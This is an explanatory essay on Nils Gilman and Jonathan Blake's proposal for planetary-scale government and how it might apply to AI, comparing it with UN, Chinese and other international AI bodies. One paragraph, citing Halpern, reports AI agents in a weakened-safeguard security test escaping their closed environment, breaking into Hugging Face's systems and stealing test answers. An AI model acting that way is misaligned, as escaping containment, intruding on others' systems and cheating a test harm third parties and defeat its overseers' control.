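# Nils Gilman's arguments for governing AI beyond the nation-state

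## Gilman's theory of government above and below the nation-state, 2021–2024

The historian and futurist Nils Gilman and the political scientist Jonathan S. Blake argue that, for some of this century's most serious problems, the nation-state is too small to control the problem itself, such as climate change or a pandemic, and too large to decide how a particular city should live with the results. They propose moving some powers up to new bodies with authority over the whole planet and others down to cities and regions. They developed this theory by working on climate and disease. Their early texts mention artificial intelligence only in passing, so readers have to apply the theory to AI themselves to see most of what it implies.

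Gilman earned a doctorate in history at Berkeley, which led to *Mandarins of the Future* (2003), a study of modernization theory, the mid-century American doctrine that poor countries could develop along the path rich ones had taken. He has never held an academic post. He told Roueché in a magazine interview, *Nils Gilman*, that he spent six and a half years at software companies and seven consulting for the US government's "three letter agencies". He also worked as a scenario planner, writing alternative futures for clients to plan against. He then spent four years as chief of staff to Berkeley's chancellor, where his office was "constantly held responsible for things over which we had not been given authority". He says that frustration shaped his views on which level of a hierarchy should make a decision. In 2017 he joined the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. An older institute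 profile, *Nils Gilman*, lists him as chief operating officer and executive vice president, but his executive role ended in 2026. The World Health Summit's *Nils Gilman* lists his present positions as senior advisor to the institute, deputy editor of its magazine, Noema, and research director of the Futurific Institute in Basel.

Blake and Gilman first published the theory in Noema in 2021, in *Governing In The Planetary Age*, where they called for a "fundamental restructuring" of government. They worked on a longer version during a residency at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in March 2022, and Stanford University Press published it in 2024 as *Children of a Modest Star*. Their later Aeon essay, *Governing for the planet*, has the clearest worked example.

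### The global and the planetary

Blake and Gilman start by distinguishing "global" from "planetary", two words that most people use interchangeably. They use "global" to describe human exchange, which covers things that move because people move them. In an interview with Long Now (2024), Gilman listed money, ideas, goods, services, drugs, weapons and trafficked people. "Planetary" describes what circulates regardless of human purposes, such as carbon, nitrogen and viruses. They take the distinction from the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who observed that the globe of globalisation and the globe of global warming are different objects. Seen as a planet, the Earth is a set of interlinked living and physical systems that includes humans but is older than humanity and likely to outlast it.

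The line between global and planetary issues is less clear than it sounds. Gilman told Roueché that space junk and oceanic plastic are planetary too, though both are manufactured. They seem to qualify because nobody controls them once they are in orbit or in the ocean. In the book's introduction, Blake and Gilman list thirteen planetary challenges, from antibiotic resistance to ocean acidification, and add that "maybe even" bioengineering and artificial intelligence belong with them. The hedge is sensible because people build, sell and copy AI models on purpose, which makes the models a global issue unless they escape human control. Blake and Gilman did raise that possibility in 2021, in a single sentence saying that AI might "reach a point beyond human control".

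### Why states and their organisations fall short

Exhaust from a car in Los Angeles warms every country, so no single state can stop climate change. Adapting to a warmer climate, however, is a local problem. Los Angeles has to cope with heat, fire and drought, and Miami with storms and a rising sea. In the 2021 essay, Blake and Gilman say that Los Angeles has more in common with Cape Town, and Miami with Dhaka, than the two American cities have with each other. But national governments are set up to coordinate the places inside their borders.

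They spend much of the book's first half on history, to show how recent this arrangement is. As late as the 1940s, perhaps half the world's people lived in colonies, mandates, protectorates and other forms of rule. The UN had 57 member states in 1947, when the designers of its New York headquarters planned an assembly hall with seats for 70. It now has 193. Long Now's interviewer highlights a 1946 Gallup poll in which 54% of Americans favoured turning the UN into a world government with its own military. Blake adds that Nkrumah and Nehru, now remembered as founders of nation-states, would have preferred other arrangements. This history shows that the nation-state is replaceable, but it is weaker evidence that a replacement would work. Nearly every former colony adopted the nation-state, even if as a second choice, which suggests that it met a need.

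The usual answer to a problem bigger than one state is an intergovernmental body, whose members are states and whose powers come from their consent. Blake and Gilman think such bodies inherit the weakness of their member states. The 154 states that signed the UN climate convention in 1992 promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but in the same text they reaffirmed their sovereign right to exploit their own resources, including fossil fuels. Officials under the convention answer to governments, which answer at best to their citizens, so nobody is accountable for the atmosphere itself. Negotiators have tried two ways around this problem. According to One Earth's summary of the book, *Children of a Modest Star and the search for governance that fits*, Blake and Gilman use the Kyoto Protocol as an example of binding rules without some major emitters, and the Paris Agreement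 as an example of wide membership secured through voluntary commitments.

Blake and Gilman make a similar argument about the World Health Organization. After COVID-19, its members set out to write a pandemic treaty by May 2024 but missed the deadline. They disagreed mainly over sharing samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens, because poorer countries feared that richer ones would use the samples to make vaccines and hoard them. Blake and Gilman instead blame sovereignty, which US Senate Republicans and the British government both invoked against the draft. Their diagnosis is only partly right, because the members did adopt an agreement in May 2025, although they left the details of sample-sharing for later. Negotiators in any planetary agency would also still disagree about who gets the vaccines.

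The claim is also too strong as they state it. So long as states treat sovereignty as sacrosanct, they write, diplomats "will never be able to effectively govern" planetary phenomena. Two counterexamples come up in *Roundtable XXVI-24*, a symposium on the book (Sluga, Dalby and colleagues, 2025). Simon Dalby, who studies environmental security, cites the agreements that protect the ozone layer as a success, and recalls the book's own discussion of how smallpox was eradicated while malaria was not. Sovereign states managed the ozone agreements by treaty and the smallpox campaign through the WHO. Both cost far less than rebuilding an energy system would. These cases are consistent with a narrower claim, that intergovernmental bodies tend to fail where cooperation costs powerful members a great deal, and costs some far more than others.

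### Planetary subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is an old rule, first Calvinist and then Catholic, for dividing authority between levels so that a larger body acts only where a smaller one cannot do the job. Blake and Gilman define planetary subsidiarity as the rule that each issue belongs with "the smallest-scale institution that can govern the issue effectively". They judge effectiveness by whether the institution helps keep the Earth habitable and serves "multispecies flourishing", meaning conditions in which complex life, including humans, can live well. Under this rule, a city would govern flood defence, but a planetary body would govern the atmosphere, because the smallest adequate scale for some issues is the Earth. Under sovereignty, by contrast, every issue goes first to the nation-state, which may delegate authority over some of them.

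The scheme has three main levels. Planetary institutions would look after habitability, each with authority over one planet-wide problem. Nation-states would keep economic development and redistribution, and also, in the 2021 version, military matters. Localities would carry out policy in ways that suit their conditions, and would trade expertise across borders, as Jakarta and Rotterdam, both low-lying and prone to floods, already do. (Dalby points out that Rotterdam can afford engineering that Jakarta cannot, which is a limit on how much a network of cities can achieve by sharing advice.)

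Blake and Gilman want separate bodies for climate, pandemics, biodiversity and other subjects, each with no power outside its own subject. Together these would not form a world government, which would hold general authority from a single centre. The approach owes much to David Mitrany, a theorist who in 1943 proposed building international cooperation one practical function at a time. Unlike in the UN system, experts in the relevant science would be at the centre of decisions and would answer to "new forms of democratic publics" instead of member governments. Their decisions would bind states.

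In their 2021 essay, Blake and Gilman wrote of "stripping the nation-state of many of its powers" and called for binding institutions for climate, health and biodiversity, plus "a wholly new planetary institution to deal with tech-related risks". They didn't say what the technology institution would do, and the two institutions they sketched in their 2024 book, *Children of a Modest Star*, deal with the atmosphere and disease. Their case against the state also narrowed. The essay relied on the sociologist Daniel Bell's remark that the state is too small for the big problems and too big for the small ones. By 2024 they saw the main problem as the state's "claim to absolute sovereignty, not its size or scale", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of the book. The later position is easier to defend because it leaves room for large states that accept limits.

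The definition leaves open who judges whether a smaller body is governing "effectively". When Dalby objected that local governments can be reactionary or tyrannical, Blake and Gilman replied, in Sluga and colleagues, that a local failure would justify moving authority to a larger institution. If the larger institution itself decides whether a locality has failed, the rule gives the locality little protection.

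### The atmosphere as a worked case

Because emissions anywhere have effects everywhere, the smallest body that can effectively limit them is a planetary one. Blake and Gilman propose one called the Planetary Atmospheric Steward. It would build on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel, and add the power to act on its findings. In a passage from the book that Gardels quotes in *The Third Great Decentering*, they write that the Steward would set "enforceable rules" on net emissions, which governments at every scale would have to obey.

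The planetary body that Blake and Gilman describe in Aeon would make few decisions, such as setting the maximum amount of carbon the world may emit in a year. National governments would receive mandates for reductions and decide which industries and regions bear the cuts, who gets compensation and who pays. Officials in regions, cities and villages would then decide "the how, not the how much", though anyone could cut by more than the minimum.

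A yearly budget for the Earth does not set national mandates, such as the share for India or the United States. Somebody has to divide the budget, and doing so redistributes wealth among nations on an enormous scale. Blake and Gilman reserve redistribution for national politics because, they argue, no other political institution has ever done it successfully. If the Steward divides the budget, it is much more than the "minimum viable" body they describe. If states bargain over the shares, they again face the difficulty that produced the Paris Agreement.

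Their Planetary Pandemic Agency would have broader duties. According to Gardels, it would monitor places where people and animals meet, including livestock farms, the wildlife trade and newly cleared forest, and act there to stop pathogens crossing into humans. In an emergency, it could order national and local governments to carry out their defence plans. It would also lead the development, production and distribution of vaccines worldwide. If funded, this work would address the fear of hoarding that held up the WHO treaty.

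Blake and Gilman do not claim to know who that would be. They base a planetary institution's authority on its function, arguing that it should have the power because the problem cannot be managed without it. In the book's conclusion, they list funding, appointments and coercion among their "unanswered questions", and repeat one from a friend, "Where are the guns?" The reviewer Sabine Selchow quotes the conclusion in Sluga and colleagues.

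### Consent, enforcement and the way there

Nathan Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute and edits Noema, admires the book but doubts that an institution's function can make it legitimate. He argues that power above the state needs a shared worldview, the consent of the governed and a way to hold officials to account, and that climate and pandemics are among the subjects that divide publics most bitterly. Alex Trembath, reviewing the book in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, asks which experts would be put in charge. He reports that Gilman thinks COVID-19 probably leaked from a laboratory. If it did, Trembath argues, some of the scientists with the best credentials for a pandemic agency belong to the circle that ran the risky research and misled the public about it.

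When Roueché put the charge of technocracy to him, Gilman agreed that the institute has "an unquestionably elite theory of change", and said that deep change also needs pressure from below, as Thurgood Marshall's lawsuits needed Martin Luther King's marches. This is a fair account of how reforms succeed, but it doesn't explain how anyone could remove the Steward's directors, and the phrase "new forms of democratic publics" names the missing piece without describing it. Gardels offers a precedent in America's Progressive Era, when elected governors handed railways and banking to expert commissions, but those commissions worked under politicians whom an existing electorate could vote out. In Blake and Gilman's favour, the present system also has a democratic gap, since people in Dhaka have no vote on emissions from Los Angeles. That gap makes the problem worth solving but doesn't answer the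 objection.

Blake and Gilman have a weaker answer on enforcement. Dalby notes that the book barely covers national security, which states usually put first, and cites the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as the kind of scheme that mutual suspicion between great powers defeated. In their reply, in Sluga and colleagues, Blake and Gilman accept that security needs more work and question whether military tools suit planetary threats: "You cannot deter a virus or compel a carbon compound." That is true, but it misses the objection, because the Steward would be trying to compel a government that wants to go on burning coal. If nation-states keep control of military matters, as they do in the 2021 essay, the largest emitters would also be the best armed.

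Trembath argues that binding rules may be unnecessary. He writes in City Journal that emissions are falling in wealthy countries, even counting the goods they import, because of national policy and cleaner technology. When states signed the Paris Agreement, modellers expected their pledges to lead to between 3.1 and 5.2 degrees of warming by the end of the century; he now puts the range at 2.1 to 3.4. This is real progress without a planetary authority, and it counts against the claim that states have simply failed, but it is still some way from success. Even the low end of the newer range is above two degrees, and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is still rising.

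The plan does not explain how to get from the present system to the proposed one. Trembath, in a short post about the review, compares it to the business plan of the underpants gnomes in the cartoon *South Park*, which has only a question mark between collecting underpants and making a profit. Blake and Gilman concede that "we do not have a map for how to get there," but they offer a theory of when change happens. They argue that institutions change during or after disasters, when people reach for ideas that are already available. Kant imagined a federation of free states in 1795, and it took two world wars to produce the League of Nations and the UN. Gilman's favourite modern example, which he gave to Roueché, is Milton Friedman, an economist he mostly disagrees with, whose views were far outside the mainstream in the early 1960s and dominated it some 25 years later.

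This is a good reason to publish the book before anyone will act on it. It is less convincing as a forecast, because such crises have so far favoured state sovereignty. The Second World War produced the UN, an organisation of sovereign states, even though world federalism had famous supporters and a majority in at least one American poll at the time. COVID-19, with which Blake and Gilman open their book, led to negotiations on a treaty whose draft reaffirmed "the principle of the sovereignty of States".

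## AI as a tool and as a problem in planetary government

Gilman has said far less about AI than about climate or disease, and he mostly discusses it as a tool for studying the Earth. The dangers of AI come up in the texts he wrote with Blake. Their 2021 essay mentions AI passing beyond human control and calls for an institution to handle technological risks. Their 2024 book lists AI among planetary challenges, but qualifies its inclusion with "maybe even".

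Blake and Gilman were more hopeful in a 2024 interview with Long Now. Gilman said that AI is "amplifying our ability to listen to non-human others". His example was a network of sensors in the Sierra Nevada that picks up chemicals released by plants and insects. Certain mixtures of these chemicals indicate that a stretch of forest is close to collapse. He compared such signals to the op-eds and town-hall speeches through which people take part in politics between elections. He also borrowed the writer Kevin Kelly's picture of future AI as a menagerie of different machine intelligences, and thought it "inevitable" that these would combine with human and animal minds into new kinds of consciousness. He called the implications for government "really pretty unimaginable right now".

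After Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024, Gilman told Roueché that AI might "figure out how to zap zoonotic viruses". He listed this among the technical fixes that would make his own theory unnecessary. In the same answer he predicted a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, perhaps soon if somebody engineers the virus, but he did not connect that danger with AI. In late 2025 he welcomed a Google system called Earth AI as "extremely exciting" in his newsletter post *The Maturing Technosphere*.

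None of these texts sets out a proposal for an AI institution. The nearest thing is the single line from 2021, which predates ChatGPT.

### AI as a way of knowing the planet

In his post, Gilman treats Earth AI as an advance in "planetary sapience", a phrase that goes back to his Berggruen colleague Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology. In *Planetary Sapience*, Bratton asks readers to imagine a sped-up film of the Earth's whole history. In the last moments, satellites appear around the planet and cables spread across it. Bratton calls this layer a "smart exoskeleton" and credits it with the discovery of climate change. Nobody can feel a shift in the planet's average temperature. Bratton explains in a later essay, republished by Long Now, that scientists know about it from satellites, from readings on land and at sea, and above all from supercomputer simulations of the past and future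 climate.

Bratton wants to act on this knowledge on a large scale. He argues that because humans changed the climate by artificial means, the response will have to be artificial too. He calls this response "terraforming", a deliberate reshaping of the Earth that includes automation and geoengineering. He complains that computing today mostly models individual people to predict their next impulse, and he wants to use it for ecology instead.

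In his post, Gilman adopted the idea of the exoskeleton but left out terraforming. He defined planetary sapience as the planet's growing ability to understand its own workings through sensors, networks and computers. In the Long Now interview, Blake repeated Bratton's line about artificial responses, but called himself and Gilman "techno-reliant" and declined to recommend any particular technology.

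Gilman's goal is a "mature technosphere", in which technology as a whole has settled into a stable relation with the living world. *Planetary Platform Automation* traces that idea to the scientists Sara Walker, David Grinspoon and Adam Frank, who describe a planet's technology eventually becoming a system that maintains itself.

Earth AI is a modest step by comparison. Google built separate models for satellite imagery, population and the environment, and connected them to an agent that runs on Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. The agent uses those models and outside data to work through questions that need several steps. An easy question is what the highest temperature in New York was in August 2020. A harder one is how many Louisiana hospitals were in the path of severe storms when Hurricane Katrina came ashore, which requires combining weather records with a map. The hardest questions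 require a forecast, such as which Indian cities will have the most vulnerable people at high risk of flooding by a given date in 2027.

In *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, Gardels discusses Earth AI alongside Aurora, which Microsoft announced in May 2025. Microsoft's scientists trained Aurora on more than a million hours of geophysical data, and others can adapt it to new tasks at modest expense. They report that it beats current official forecasts of air quality, ocean waves, tropical cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather, with far less computation.

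Gardels draws much larger conclusions from the two systems than Gilman's post draws from one. He sees in them the prospect of human, machine and Earth intelligences merging, and he expects later generations to see today's nationalism as a last hurrah. The merger has some basis in what Gilman told Long Now, but the political forecast is Gardels's own. Gardels also quotes Gilman's post at length but omits its warning about the data behind Earth AI. Much of that data comes from US government agencies, including the weather service, the Centers for Disease Control and the Census, and Gilman thinks its reliability is "at grave risk". He writes that no amount of computing will help if the inputs are corrupt.

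That warning is the most useful part of the post for a theory of government. If everyone's picture of the Earth depends on one country's agencies, one administration can spoil it for everyone, which is a reason to have a planetary institution collect and keep the data. Gilman does not make this argument in the post, but it follows easily from his theory, and such an institution would provoke less resistance than one that caps emissions. However, better knowledge will not replace a cap on emissions. Governments promised in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, long before either system existed, and afterwards they mostly lacked the will to pay for it.

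### Whether AI is planetary or global

AI models look global if the test is whether people move a thing on purpose. A company decides to train a model, owns it, sells access to it and can switch it off, and a court or regulator can find the company. If these were AI's only relevant features, it would belong with trade and finance, and Blake and Gilman's theory would add little.

But companies also drill for oil and sell it on purpose, and the carbon dioxide from burning it is the theory's main example of a planetary problem. A product can therefore have planetary effects even if a company owns it. Among AI systems, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, come closest to this pattern because the developer cannot recall the copies. In that respect they resemble plastic in the ocean, which Gilman does count as planetary.

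Models that a company keeps to itself can also escape its control. In *A Government of Agents*, Halpern (2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal security test, for which the company had deliberately weakened the safety refusals of its AI agents, the agents escaped from their closed environment onto the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. This loss of control was more like an industrial accident than a virus, because there was a known company to hold responsible and nothing in Halpern's account suggests that the agents went on spreading.

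Some writers define the planetary broadly enough to include AI. *Planetary Platform Automation* counts technology as part of the planetary, along with biology, geology and chemistry. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, treats both subjects as human interventions from inside the systems they alter, and stresses how much about each is unknowable. But so wide a definition also makes container ships and mobile phones planetary, which removes the contrast with the global. Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, argue that the world should govern AI as a global commons, with coordinated measures against its social, environmental and safety risks. Their proposal does not show that AI is already a commons, and they name the pursuit of monopoly power as one driver of these risks.

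The most defensible answer is that the AI industry is global and some of its possible effects are planetary, such as a pathogen designed with a model's help or a system that copies itself faster than people can remove it. This fits Blake and Gilman's "maybe even" well enough, but it exposes a gap in their standard of habitability and flourishing. If AI let one government or company dominate everyone else while the forests and the climate stayed in good order, the planet would still be habitable. The harm would count as a loss of flourishing only if that term were broad enough to include most of politics.

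### Three AI matters at three levels

Gilman has not said which parts of AI belong at which level of government. The assignments here are inferences from his principle of planetary subsidiarity, under which each issue should be governed at the smallest scale that can handle it adequately.

No single state can protect itself alone from the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, a country that bans the model remains exposed to the disease as long as another country allows it. A planetary institution should therefore set the limits. If modeled on Blake and Gilman's climate body, it would decide which capabilities nobody may release without safeguards, and national regulators would decide how to license and inspect models.

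The pattern fits AI badly in one respect, because dangerous capability has no unit like the tonne of carbon, which lets a planetary body set a maximum and leave the rest to others. Somebody has to test each new model and judge the results, which would draw the institution into constant detailed decisions. A smaller agreement might also be enough if companies in only two or three countries can build such models, at least until others catch up or somebody publishes the weights.

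Liability and labour rules would stay with nation-states. Gilman told Long Now that states would keep "managing economies and distributional outcomes", and a country can decide who pays when an AI system injures someone, or how far employers may use AI to hire and dismiss. But if AI moves income from workers in many countries to shareholders in one, the governments that lose out cannot tax profits outside their jurisdiction. Blake and Gilman leave redistribution to the nation-state, so their scheme has no obvious level of government to handle this problem.

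The town or county is a sensible place to decide where to build data centres, because the neighbours live with the construction, the noise and the demand on local water.

A town can settle only part of a dispute over a data center. If it refuses, the data center may be built in a poorer town with fewer choices. Electricity prices depend on a regional grid, and the power stations' emissions would count against the planetary carbon budget wherever the data center stood. Gardels mentions Suncatcher, a Google plan to put solar-powered computing in orbit so that it can grow without using up the Earth's resources. No town governs orbit, and Gilman already counts the debris there as a planetary problem.

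A town has an advantage over the proposed planetary institutions because it can ask the people affected by a decision for their direct consent. But a town that turns away a data centre has no say over what AI models can do once a company trains them elsewhere.

### Halpern's criticism of automated government

Orit Halpern, a historian of science and technology, writes about the same family of systems, including Google's forecasting models and Nvidia's Earth-2, though her essay does not mention Gilman or planetary sapience. She uses the term "agentic governance" for handing decisions from people to automated systems on the assumption that the planet is always in crisis and too complex for human minds.

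Halpern objects partly to the kind of knowledge AI weather models provide. They learn from past data which conditions tend to come before a storm, without simulating the physics that produces it. She grants that their short-term forecasts are often accurate and sometimes better than those of physics-based models, but she worries that a government using them can "prepare for the hurricane without acknowledging why hurricanes are getting worse".

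Halpern is also concerned with who decides. She describes a 2021 marketing video from Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armies and health services. In the video, an analyst watches the Taiwan Strait, the software picks out suspicious ships and proposes courses of action, and drones and ships are moving within ninety seconds. The analyst has chosen among options that the software framed, with no time to consider the history or politics of the event. Halpern concedes that Palantir's products may not work as advertised. She finds the same haste in "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators suspend the ordinary rules so that a company can try out a product. Public debate, which should come before a consequential decision, then happens afterwards or not at all.

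Blake and Gilman can answer the point about knowledge, because their Planetary Atmospheric Steward could not run on pattern-matching forecasts. Setting a maximum for carbon requires a causal account of how much it warms the planet. Halpern notes that governments around the world are cutting the agencies that monitor the environment, which also worries Gilman.

Gilman's answer on who makes decisions is less developed. "Humans are still doing the bulk of the governing, no doubt," he said in the Long Now interview, and he took from COVID-19 the lesson that politicians must choose while the science is unsettled and revise their choices later. On that view, a forecast informs a decision, but politicians make it and can be blamed for it. This works for a yearly carbon limit but is less reassuring for the Planetary Pandemic Agency, which could give orders to governments in an emergency, when officials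 would be most tempted to accept whatever the software recommended. Gilman's hope of hearing from forests raises the same problem, because software would have to turn a chemical signal into a political claim, and its designers would have a large say in what that claim was.

The criticism applies more strongly to Bratton, because he wants computing to help with the "enforcement of a shared future" as well as with understanding. Gardels endorses Bratton's vision in *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, but he also raises the fear behind the criticism, recalling a 1989 conversation with the social critic Ivan Illich, who foresaw "technologically assisted management of man from sperm to worm".

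Like Gilman, Halpern looks for a remedy in the design of institutions. She prefers Destination Earth, the European Union's digital model of the planet, to the products of Palantir and Nvidia because public bodies fund it and deliberate over it, and it aims to open its data and results to everyone. Gilman's post does not discuss what Google's ownership of Earth AI would mean for a public body that came to depend on it. Such a body would need at least the right to inspect the models and to keep using them if the company changed its plans. European public ownership also leaves a gap, because Destination Earth draws on weather data from the whole world but is accountable only to Europeans.

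## Proposed international AI bodies compared with Gilman's model, 2023–2026

In spring 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for "superintelligence efforts", meaning attempts to build AI far more capable than people. The IAEA is an intergovernmental body that promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects states to check that they are not diverting it to weapons. The founders' proposal was more specific than Blake and Gilman's one-line call, two years earlier, for a planetary institution to handle technological risks. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the founders' idea.

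The enthusiasm for a single institution lasted less than a year. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reported that the search for one had faded. Klein and Patrick expected a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies with different members and purposes and nobody in charge of the whole. Climate policy already has one, which includes the UN's climate convention and scientific panel, development banks and a network of cities. For AI they listed four jobs: assessing the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. A patchwork could give each job to whichever countries were willing, and could start before anyone ratified a treaty. But it could also leave gaps, duplicate work and let a country unhappy with one forum set up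 another.

In October 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* found governments working on AI in three settings: groups of countries with similar views, a limited agreement between the United States and China about AI incidents, and UN processes open to every country. China has also founded its own organisation.

### Why the nuclear analogy faded

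In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, explains what went wrong with the idea of an IAEA for AI. Nuclear energy relies on well-defined techniques and on materials that only some countries have. Bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither. His argument holds for using a model but less well for making one. Training a frontier model requires enormous data centres and advanced chips, which come from a handful of countries, so inspectors would at least know where to look.

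Weak political support was a bigger problem for the proposed agency than the flawed analogy. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in late 2024, they asked Guterres to propose an office that would coordinate the UN's AI work using existing resources, and they did not mention an agency.

Chesterman also reviews a history by Waqar Zaidi that bears directly on Gilman's theory, although neither Chesterman nor Zaidi discusses the theory. Between the 1920s and 1940s, campaigners in Britain and the United States tried to put aviation, and later atomic energy, under international control. The Economist supported them on aviation because "flying is supra-national in its very nature". Blake and Gilman likewise derive a planetary institution's authority from the nature of the problem. Some of the campaigners wanted an international air force. Article 43 of the UN Charter instead called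 for member states to negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" to lend their own forces to the Security Council. No state has ever concluded one. Governments could accept that aviation was international by nature and still keep control of their aircraft, and they have as much reason to keep control of AI. Aviation did come under modest international oversight, which is probably a better guide to what to expect for AI.

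### The bodies in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations, the panel's main task is to produce an annual, evidence-based report on AI's opportunities and risks. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists 40 people from all five UN regions, with backgrounds in universities, companies, civil society and government. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company. They can advise governments but not give them orders.

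The panel presented a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and plans a fuller one for 2027. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) lists governments, technology companies, academics and civil society among the participants in the discussions. Guterres announced several initiatives there, including a child-safety pledge and a global fund for AI, which Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe as unfinished business for the next Secretary-General.

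On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Besides China, the founding members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua's summary of the agreement gives its aims as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. It mentions no power to inspect a laboratory or penalise a member. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres also attended and told the audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries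 or a handful of companies".

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), made their own appeal in Time magazine that September. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Four days later The Elders, a group of former leaders to which Robinson belongs, called on the United States and China to take the lead in negotiating common safety standards. Neither the article nor The Elders' statement of principles is binding. The OPCW is still a useful precedent, because its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. They can do so because governments signed a convention and then made their own companies comply.

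### How close they come to a planetary institution

Blake and Gilman's texts on planetary government do not assess any of these AI bodies. The comparison below applies their general criteria.

| Body | Who belongs | Where authority comes from | Remit | What lower levels keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake and Gilman's planetary institution | Experts who answer to new kinds of democratic public | The function it performs | One planet-wide problem | How to meet its binding limits |
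| An agency on the IAEA model | States | A treaty | Inspection of the most capable AI | Most other AI policy |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | A General Assembly resolution | Assessment of AI | Every decision |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with companies, academics and civil society taking part | The UN's member states | AI governance in general | Every decision |
| WAICO | 29 founding states | A treaty | AI cooperation and governance in general | Everything its members do not agree to share |

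The scientific panel on AI comes closest to Gilman's model. It could serve as the foundation for a stronger body, just as Blake and Gilman would build their Planetary Atmospheric Steward on the UN's climate panel. It is a better foundation in one respect, because its members serve independently of governments, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. But that independence may depend on the panel's lack of power, since governments would fight over appointments if its findings could stop a company from releasing a model.

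WAICO is another forum of states, so Blake and Gilman's complaint about such bodies fully applies to it. Its remit is also far broader than that of the body they propose. But it responds to a demand for access to AI that their model mostly leaves to national governments. A UN advisory body, for which Chesterman was principal researcher, found that the seven rich countries of the G7 belonged to all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred other countries belonged to none. Many developing countries, Chesterman writes, worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse. An institution that offered them only limits on frontier models would give them little reason to join. Under the IAEA's bargain, countries that gave up the bomb got help with peaceful nuclear technology. WAICO could make a similar offer more easily than a body that only sets limits.

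Other proposals each match one feature of the model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI. Türk called for agreed international red lines, which would resemble the Steward's division of labour if they fixed a few prohibitions and left countries to decide how to enforce them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in Gilman's magazine, Noema, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her proposal comes closer than any other to describing the "new forms of democratic publics" that Blake and Gilman left vague, though the assembly would still need some governments to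 carry out its decisions.

Like Carnegie's patchwork, Blake and Gilman's scheme is weakened by having no authority above its separate bodies. If somebody used an AI model to design a virus, the technology body and the pandemic agency would both have a claim to act, and nobody would have the power to decide which should go first.

### Two governments and a few companies

Every country emits carbon, so a climate body can make progress while some large emitters refuse to take part. Frontier AI, however, is developed by what The Elders call "a small number of mostly private companies, concentrated in two countries". If the United States or China refused to admit inspectors, a planetary institution could not enter the data centres there, test unreleased models or punish the developers, even if every other country accepted its authority.

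The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI early in 2026, even though the panel can only advise. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat*. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China is more welcoming to international organisations, but hosting one in Shanghai requires much less of it than admitting foreign inspectors to a Chinese laboratory would.

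Consent from governments might not be enough either. Chesterman thinks the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power. By 2022, companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Government lawyers who try to apply existing law to these companies are "hopelessly outgunned", and most states outside the European Union hesitate to pass new laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. People who use AI have an interest in controlling it but lack the leverage of the companies, which have little interest in limiting themselves if it costs them profit. The UN is poorly equipped to change this, since its members are states. In its first resolution on AI, in March 2024, the General Assembly merely encouraged the private sector to obey the law.

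This complicates Gilman's theory, in which the state's claim to absolute sovereignty is the main obstacle, because part of the problem with AI is that states use too little of the sovereignty they have. A planetary institution that works by giving mandates to national governments depends on those governments being able to control their own companies.

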